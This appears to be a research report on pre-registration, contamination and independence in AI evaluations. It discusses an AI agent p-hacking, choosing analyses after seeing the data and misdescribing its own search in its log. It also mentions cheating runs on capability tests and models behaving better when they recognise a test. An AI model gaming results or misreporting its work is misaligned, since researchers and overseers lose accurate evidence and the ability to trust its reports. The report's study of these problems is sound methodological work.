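An agent that tested each of the 18 measurements once and reported the best would find something significant at most about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched further, for example among subgroups or regression formulas. The individual analyses were valid, since GPT-6-Luna's programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time when the researchers ran them on new data without an effect. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

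The request for a compelling finding means that this p-hacking wasn't entirely unprompted, but researchers often make requests like this. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data. In another experiment, GPT-6-Luna ran regressions on six survey questions about welfare, which it recorded in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the question with the clearest negative estimate. An agent's account of its own search therefore can't replace the full log, which matters for Vaccaro's proposal that researchers disclose their pilot tests.

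Agents don't always behave this way. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a famous study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result, it declined to pick the smallest p-value from about 30 analyses, and its choice of analysis did not depend on the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two longer projects in which agents started with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers read the agents' code and raw model calls and found no significant cheating on the objective, although 7 of the 11 people they surveyed had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two projects are too few to establish how often agents behave well.

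Cheap reruns also make it possible to measure an agent's selection, which nobody can do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent and give it the same task on many random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples by whether the original analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one, then count how often the agent chooses that analysis again in each group. If u is the reported p-value, a₁ the rate of choosing it again in the favourable group and a₀ the rate in the other group, the corrected p-value is

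u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In the welfare example, the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which raises the p-value from u = 0.0123 to 0.030. The finding is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than the agent reported.

Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment. They compared the agent's own p-value and the corrected p-value with a test of employment chosen before anyone saw the data.

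| Test | Significant when there is no effect | Significant when employment rises 6.2 points | Significant when employment rises 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna's reported p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrected p-value, 240 reruns | 2% | 50% | 88% |
| Test chosen in advance | 5% by design | 79% | 99% |

With 640 reruns per analysis, the corrected test's false positive rate was 5.1%. The test chosen in advance needed no reruns and detected the smaller effect far more often. But it looked at the right outcome, and a researcher who registered a test of self-rated health would have found nothing. The correction is more useful when researchers don't know which outcome to test. However, in 19 of 99 trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the correction gave no estimate. The method also assumes that the person using the agent doesn't rewrite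 the prompt after seeing a result.

Using an agent could also make registration more credible. A researcher can keep the data out of the agent's workspace until it has written its plan, and the log will show the order of events, whereas a psychologist can only promise not to have looked at the data first. Withholding the data works less well when the agent may have seen it in training. In the minimum-wage experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original paper by name in 18.7% of its logs, although nobody had told it where the data came from.

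## Who has pre-registered AI evaluations, and who asks for it?

In December 2020 a NeurIPS workshop accepted machine-learning papers that contained no results. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues argued in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that reviewers mostly reward papers that beat the best existing score, so researchers leave out their failures and other groups waste time repeating them. Researchers submitted a question, their reasons for asking it and a plan of experiments to the workshop. Reviewers judged the reasons and the plan, and the researchers ran the experiments only after acceptance. This is the registered-report model, which some of the organisers had tried on a small scale in computer vision the year before.

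The workshop ran again in 2021. *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' site for that round, gives the timetable. Authors had to submit proposals of up to five pages by 19 September. They received decisions on 22 October and had until 7 May 2022 to submit their results. Reviewers would then check that the authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments, and negative results were welcome.

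Many authors in the first round completed their papers. PMLR's published volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 completed papers. Eight of the accepted proposals earned a talk, and seven of those are in the volume. The eighth is *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), whose web page lists the results as "forthcoming in PMLR". The organisers probably gave talks to the strongest proposals, so the completion rate for all accepted proposals may have been lower.

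In the second round, most authors did not publish results with the workshop. The organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's entry for the volume, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three completed papers. Submitting results was optional, and the other seven teams may have published elsewhere. But an author whose idea fails has little reason to write a longer paper about it for a small workshop, so some failures may have gone unreported despite the promise to publish them. The site lists all ten proposals, so readers can at least see which ones have no results in the volume, whereas unpublished failures ordinarily leave no public record.

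*The pre-registration workshop*, in which Albanie, Henriques and colleagues announced the 2021 round, called the 2020 round a "successful pilot study" and mentioned several requests to repeat it. Those requests are evidence of interest, but they don't show whether the papers were more reliable than ordinary ones. The workshops had little influence on the main conferences. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams described them in 2025 as small initiatives with few submissions, and noted that AI research venues do not require pre-registration.

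### Objections from language research

Researchers who study language processing have argued about pre-registration in more detail. For *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned the term, two of which shared a registration of their own. They drew up questions for several kinds of study. Before an experiment, researchers would state the hypothesis, the measure, the settings and how they will split the data. Before analysing a system's errors, they would state which errors they expect and how they will choose the outputs to inspect, because otherwise it is easy to pick a few amusing failures and treat them as typical.

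For hypotheses that come from looking at data, they suggest registering either a follow-up on a new test set or only the part in which people judge the output.

Søgaard and colleagues responded with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one in favour of pre-registration and one sceptical. The sceptic points out that few language papers introduce new data, so most researchers would be registering plans for test sets that they or others had already used. The supporter replies that this might encourage people to build new test sets, which would be good. Thomas and colleagues later proposed waiting for a new model, which is another way to obtain results that nobody has seen.

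The sceptic also doubts that pre-registration would lead to more published negative results. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it works, but would have to try every reasonable setting to show that it doesn't help. This is a good objection to registering broad claims about techniques, but evaluations usually support narrower claims. If an agent solves 10 of 60 hacking tasks with a given scaffold and budget, the low score is informative as long as nobody takes it to mean that the agent can't hack.

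Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require pre-registration only where it can tolerate little risk, for example in medical or legal decision support. Reviewers could then reject a confirmatory paper on such a subject if the researchers had not pre-registered the study. Elsewhere, Søgaard and colleagues think mistakes do little harm because other researchers can quickly correct them, while extra checks would also suppress true findings. Tests of dangerous abilities belong in the low-tolerance group, though the more harmful mistake in these tests is usually missing an ability rather than falsely reporting one.

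Machine-learning researchers also need to tune a model before they can say exactly what they will test, so *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a registration in two stages. Before training, the researchers record the learning problem, the variables, the measures of success and the baselines. After training and validation, but before they open the test data, they record the final method. The paper reports a study in which six doctoral students were observed using the protocol to predict depression from a survey of American teenagers. Six students are enough to find confusing questions on the form, but not to measure whether the protocol reduces false findings.

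### Registering without a workshop

Some machine-learning researchers now register plans on their own, often by saving them in version control, software that records every change to a set of files. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, the researchers saved every confirmatory prediction and threshold before the relevant data existed or before they had read it, and added later changes as dated amendments. In a ledger, they mark each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and they never count an unscoreable prediction as a pass. They also named in advance results that would refute their claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. They have left three replication runs unexamined so that they can test further registered predictions on them.

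For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), researchers saved each plan in a public repository before the pilot experiment. The paper reports a negative result for a group of methods for shrinking language models, tested only on small models. It also discloses that the researchers wrote a program to check the plans automatically but never connected it to the project, and found no evidence that it ever ran. Readers therefore have to rely on the dates in the repository.

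*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, was registered on the Open Science Framework, and the researchers list their deviations from the registration. They say the registration was time-stamped before they posted the paper. This is weak assurance, because teams normally analyse their data before posting a paper.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

Horton's objection to registering quick, inexpensive experiments doesn't apply to trials of whether AI helps people, because a trial with human participants can't be rerun in thirty seconds. One of the best-known of these trials shows what researchers can and can't commit to in advance without a public registration.

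In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI tools would be allowed on each task. Because the programmers had already defined the tasks, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting the AI-assisted work into smaller pieces.

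Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions, and paid them according to their accuracy. The economists predicted a 39% reduction and the machine-learning experts 38%.

The methods section mentions no public registration, so readers can't compare the analysis with a plan. The recorded forecasts serve part of the same purpose, since they establish that the result went against expectation. Flexible analysis could have changed the size of the slowdown, but probably not its direction. The raw difference in average times was 34%, and it fell to 19% after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be. Other ways of calculating the effect also gave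 a slowdown. The results didn't depend on whether the researchers included 25 early tasks that they had assigned by a different random method.

The explanations for the slowdown are much less certain. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and warned that they had too little data to test so many. For example, the only programmer with more than 50 hours' experience with the main AI tool worked about 25% faster when using it, which suggested that practice might matter. After publication, another programmer told the researchers about having had over 100 hours' experience. Including that programmer's tasks would have reduced the estimated gain to roughly zero. The researchers reported the error but kept the original chart to treat all the programmers' answers alike.

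METR began a follow-up in August 2025. METR (2026) reports separate estimates for programmers who returned from the first trial and for new participants.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning programmers | Follow-up, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI is allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

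Both follow-up intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

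Suppose AI saves a programmer 4% of the time on two-thirds of their tasks and 40% on the other third, and the programmer withholds that third from the trial. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, although the average across all tasks is 16% if they are equally long. Pre-registering the analysis would not change the result, because the programmer introduces the bias by withholding tasks before there is any data to analyse.

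METR's decision to treat its data as unreliable would have been easier to check if it had registered a rule for this beforehand, such as a maximum share of withheld tasks. A team that discounts a result after seeing it could be doing so because it dislikes the result. METR has a good defence, since Becker and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that heavy AI users might avoid such a trial.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models "cause material acceleration", but notes that the method had become unreliable. The full account, however, calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to one condition throughout. Keeping programmers in one condition would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but it would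 probably deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several developers of advanced models have published safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would require the company to add safeguards or delay a release. These commitments resemble a pre-registered decision rule because the company says what it will do before it knows how the next model will perform, but they are usually much less specific. A framework may describe an ability in one sentence, such as giving substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and leave the company's evaluators to choose the tasks, token budget and pass mark.

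These open choices can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a framework set the threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it with cheating runs counted as failures (11.3 hours) and above it with those runs discarded (71 hours). A framework with no rule for scoring cheating would allow either result.

Companies also have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could not rule that out. This is close to the upper-bound rule in the 60-task example.

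A company can also change the framework itself. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 revision removed it from the tracked categories and left it to the company's other policies. OpenAI made the change openly and may have had good reasons for it. But researchers who drop a pre-registered outcome still have to report that they had planned to measure it, usually beside the results. A framework gives outsiders similar protection only if the company keeps earlier versions available and reports each model's results against the version in force when testing began.

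### Plenty of advice, few rules

The clearest official endorsement of pre-registration for AI evaluations comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its July 2026 guidance calls pre-registration "best practice", but only in the list of terms at the end, and does not mention it by name in the steps evaluators should follow.

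NAAIMES recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run anything, record every setting they tried and dropped, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. They should also divide the test items into three separate sets, with a handful for initial exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split makes scores on small benchmarks much less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, the final set would have only 40 to 59 questions, and the standard error of a score of 77% would rise from 3 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. A team with few questions could instead tune on similar items from elsewhere.

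The guidance is voluntary and covers automated tests of language models. It leaves tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards and trials with people to other documents, although many tests of dangerous abilities take one of these forms.

NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations is also voluntary. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, described its practices as preliminary and took comments until 31 March. NAAIMES still cited it as an initial public draft in July.

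The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice carries more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Validity here means that the test measures what it claims to and that the result holds in real conditions. As NAAIMES summarises it, the requirement does not oblige companies to pre-register. An advance plan would help a company argue for internal validity, but the company could try to demonstrate all three after the test.

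Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI conferences and journals to make pre-registration mandatory, and concede that publishers and reviewers would have to agree. Any such rule would need to specify whether it requires preregistration or a registered report. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026), a template for a neighbouring field, treats the two as the same thing. A researcher can post a plan in an afternoon, but registered reports would be a much larger commitment for conferences that already struggle to find enough reviewers.

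Medicine has a stricter norm. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before they recruit the first participant, although Søgaard and colleagues note that not everyone has adopted this. They also point out that clinical researchers have an obvious time to register, before they assign the first patient to a treatment, whereas language researchers have no equivalent because they mostly work with existing data.

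Evaluators can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives them access, and NAAIMES builds its definition of pre-registration around that moment. Under this definition, evaluators should document, review and approve their experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start setting up the model. The definition doesn't call for a public copy or an independent time-stamp, so an outsider would have to take the evaluator's word for when the plan was finished.

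## Can a test be kept secret and still be checked?

Anyone who doubts a score needs the questions and the logs to check it. But once an evaluator publishes a question, it may end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then answer correctly from memory. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. The Canadian government department ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to withhold items that explain how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, techniques that defeated a model's safeguards, and part of any test that could leak into training data. When evaluators follow this advice, readers must trust scores that outsiders can't reproduce.

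Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that no published benchmark with fixed questions is safe from leaks. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. They put preventing leaks ahead of reproducibility when the two conflict. This conclusion suits their employer, Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that runs competitions with hidden tests. How much reproducibility evaluators should give up for secrecy depends on how much leaks change scores.

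### How much contamination inflates scores

Some models can recite parts of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models with only their initial training on large amounts of text) a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other test questions, with the official answers, that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 35% of GPQA's main set, which includes the 198 Diamond questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from the other two.

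The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE might have answered many of the recited questions correctly anyway, so the 16.6-point drop doesn't measure how much memorisation inflated its score. It correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions that it did not recite, compared with 98.6% of all OpenBookQA questions. Either it is good at such questions or it had memorised some that it didn't recite.

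Measuring the inflation requires knowing exactly what a model has seen. Singh (*LeakScale*, 2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four plausible options and no way to work out the correct one from the task. He trained two copies of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so only one copy had seen the answer to any given task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, and by about the same amount when he reworded the tasks. Without exposure the models could only guess, so the gain may be different on questions that a capable model can solve.

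Inflated scores don't necessarily change which model comes out ahead. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' scores on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. Deliberately training models on the test questions raised their scores on the original wording by about 19 points more than on the new wording. But when they ranked 47 public models by each set of scores, no model moved more than three places. Rewording may miss some contamination, since the gain in the *LeakScale* experiment persisted on reworded questions, but newly written questions also gave a similar ranking. However, the 47 models are several generations old, and ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests that contamination is no longer spread so evenly across models.

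Coding benchmarks are especially prone to leaks because their tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the public files for SWE-Bench Pro include the project's later history, where an agent can look up the fix. Removing that history lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.5% to 50.6% and that of GPT-5.4 by only 3.3 points, and a difference that large can easily change a ranking.

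Developers can also remove suspect items. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens three coding benchmarks for problems that its model seems to have memorised and leaves those problems out of its headline scores. Readers then have to trust Anthropic's judgement about which problems to drop.

### The DeepSeek V4 evaluation

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). Two of the benchmarks were held-out tests: PortBench, which CAISI built, and a part of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps from the public.

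| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
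| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, sets the model's chance of success at 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI scaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI compared these values with the trend in the best US models and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

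Three of the nine benchmarks, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, account for V4's deficit against Opus 4.6. V4 averaged 41% on these three and Opus 56%. On the other six, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 87%. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain, so the three benchmarks carry half the total weight and the two held-out tests carry 30%.

Contamination of the older benchmarks would explain this pattern, but so would their low difficulty. All the models in the table scored at least 92% on the three mathematics contests, leaving little room for a gap. V4 also trailed Opus by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's hacking platform and does not count as held out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the two explanations are connected because easy items are more likely to appear in training data.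 As a result, much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from its few hard, unleaked items.

DeepSeek's own technical report includes a different set of benchmarks, on which V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then roughly two months old. The disagreement is smaller than two months versus eight, though, because DeepSeek's report also puts the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

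### What critics can and can't check

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the possibility that CAISI has a political agenda and pointed to an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, in which the US lead is steady rather than growing. CAISI's position gives some grounds for suspicion. NIST's announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation includes a promise that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, "will ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI".

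A private test could favour US models without anyone intending it. If CAISI's engineers debugged PortBench by watching US models attempt it, they would have fixed the faults that affected those models and could have missed faults that affect only DeepSeek's. CAISI could run V4 on machines it controlled because the weights are public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so CAISI probably had to send its questions to servers run by the developers or their cloud partners. This would have helped the US models only if a developer had kept the questions and trained on them, and there is no evidence that any did.

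CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so its copy of the model was probably not faulty. But GPQA questions hardly need a scaffold, so the matching score is little evidence that V4 was set up well for the tests in which it had to act over many steps. For those, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a limited token budget (1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking tasks). AISI found that some models gain more than others from a larger budget, so raising the limit might widen or narrow the gap.

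CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. If it kept to this, it could not have tested V4 on 20 benchmarks and reported only the nine on which V4 looked worst. But CAISI had already tested three earlier DeepSeek models and could have had a good idea of their weaknesses when it chose the benchmarks. Choosing in advance also does not show that the private tasks are fair, that the grading code works or that equal weights for the five domains are reasonable. CAISI mentions no public registration, so readers have to trust its account of when it chose. Publishing a hash of the plan and the private tasks would have shown when it committed to them without revealing their contents.

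The commitment also does not cover every comparison in CAISI's write-up. One chart panel shows only benchmarks on which V4 trails US models, so its benchmarks were selected based on results. The eight-month estimate is more reliable because it uses the whole set.

Outsiders could check some of this without seeing the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation can run V4 on its own held-out items and compare its result with CAISI's 46%. PortBench has no independent owner, but CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of it and could also lend the test to another government institute, preferably one with less at stake in the competition between the United States and China.

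The estimate describes one model in April. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash about 3% behind the leading US model on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). This percentage gap can't be converted directly into months.

### Ways to check without publishing

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which it holds the test data and runs the models itself. Outside organisations can submit unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers can submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST will publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety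 (Defense One, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

Participants must trust NIST to keep the data private and treat every model alike. They must also trust whoever supplied a dataset to have labelled it correctly and not to have shared it with a developer. Outside suppliers make it harder for NIST to skew a test, but critics who think CAISI is biased against Chinese models may not regard NIST, its parent agency, as neutral.

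Kaggle competitions can keep their test questions secret by running submitted models on a machine with no network access. Everyone faces new questions at the same time. Some competitions go further and use questions whose answers don't exist when entries close. In the Konwinski Prize, which Sculley and colleagues describe, organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software faults reported during that time. In a protein competition, laboratories worked out the answers only after entries closed.

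Competitors must trust the organiser, and Kaggle's owner, Google, also sells models. Testing on future data requires less trust, since even the organiser can't leak answers that nobody has. Organisers can still make mistakes, as in a competition to find signals from extraterrestrials, where the files' timestamps revealed the answers. Offline competitions also exclude many of the strongest models, because the companies that own them won't hand over the weights.

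Evaluators can publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. Critics can then look for faults in the public questions, and a model that does much better on those than on the secret ones was probably trained on the public ones. ISED recommends keeping a large proportion secret, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Small benchmarks are poorly suited to this check. If an evaluator splits GPQA-Diamond into two halves of 99 questions, a model that scores around 77% would have to score about 12 points higher on the public half for the gap to be statistically significant, which is more than the largest gain in Singh's experiment. With 1,000 questions in each half, a gap of about 4 points would be enough. Readers must also trust that the evaluator split the questions at random, since a harder private half would make an uncontaminated model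 look contaminated.

**Retiring old questions.** LiveBench keeps its newest questions private and publishes older ones. Publication lets outsiders find errors that the makers missed. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Similar faults in a secret benchmark could go unnoticed for years. Readers must trust the evaluator until the questions are published. After that, a hash released earlier can assure them that the published questions are the ones used. Evaluators also have to stop using retired questions, but CAISI used SWE-bench Verified two months after OpenAI had abandoned it.

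### Outside evaluators, and who pays them

Developers can also let outside evaluators examine a model under an agreement. The evaluators see material that the public can't, and readers rely on their account of it. These agreements often leave evaluators little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

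In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that give them deeper access, including to some unreleased models, training data and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

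Money and personal ties can weaken an evaluator's independence even when the contract is good. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it receives free use of their models and has disclosed that this encourages a cordial relationship. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture, the consulting firm that will place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business promoting Anthropic's products. Disclosure helps readers judge such conflicts, but NPR found no mention of Accenture's conflict in the two companies' press releases.

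A developer can pay for a test and still give up control of the result. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety evaluation of a later version of V4. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. These terms remove the most obvious ways to influence the report, but an evaluator that wants more commissions still has a reason not to upset its client.

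It also matters who owns the test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI are also key designers of the tests used to govern it. For example, CAISI compared OpenAI's models with DeepSeek's on FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed. V4 scored 2 points above Opus 4.6 on it, so the test shows no sign of favouring US companies in general, but it could still suit OpenAI's own models. An owner can decide who gets to take a private test and whether anyone sees the score, so the terms should settle both before the first run.

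Even generous access doesn't guarantee useful findings, as Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator might spend four months inside a company, find nothing alarming, and leave readers unsure whether there was nothing to find or it looked in the wrong place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise during its development or internal use. Apollo's business depends on getting more access, but the argument holds regardless.

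Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Evaluators also need to say what they expect to find. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists four claims to assess, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Apollo could make its reports much easier to judge by registering, before it sees the evidence, what would count against each claim.

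## How does an adversarial collaboration work?

Contradictory findings persist in the social sciences, and *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) argues that open practices cannot fully solve the problem. When two groups disagree, one usually publishes a critique in a journal, followed by a reply and a rejoinder. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and economics Nobel laureate, thought these exchanges were a waste of effort because "hardly anyone ever admits an error" (quoted in *Adversarial Collaborations*, a blog post by three psychologists on Unsafe Science). He wanted opponents to design a study together instead.

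### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried this on a dispute of their own. They then published a protocol, which Kahneman had drafted and all three revised after the experience:

1. **Propose a joint study** instead of writing a critique. If the sides differ deeply, they ask a colleague whom both trust to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, settles disagreements and collects the data.
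2. **Agree on a test.** Each side looks for results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says beforehand how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter records these predictions.
3. **Repeat any disputed unpublished work** as part of the first study.
4. **Accept that the first study will be inconclusive.** Each side may then propose one more experiment.
5. **Publish one paper together.** The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. If the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.
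6. **Leave the data with the arbiter,** who may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
7. **Work to agreed deadlines,** because delay breeds discord.
8. **Give the arbiter the casting vote** on where to publish, and warn editors that requests for major revisions could cause impossible problems.

An ordinary pre-registration fixes the analysis but lets the losing side explain the result away, so the second step requires interpretations as well as predictions. The three psychologists believed their method was new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

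In an adversarial collaboration the opponents are researchers, and the test itself may be ordinary. "Adversarial" has other uses in AI testing. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to make it misbehave, for example by looking for prompts that get past its safeguards. Adversarial inputs are test items that somebody has altered or selected because models get them wrong. In both cases the opponent is the model, and a single team can do the work. An adversarial collaboration can also use red-teaming. A company that trusts its safeguard and a critic who doesn't could agree on a red-team exercise, including how many hours the attackers get and what counts as a breach.

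### Linda and the bank tellers

The 2001 dispute began with a puzzle about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and worried about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They concluded that people judge probability by resemblance. One version of the puzzle asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that its wording explained part of the effect, because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" can.

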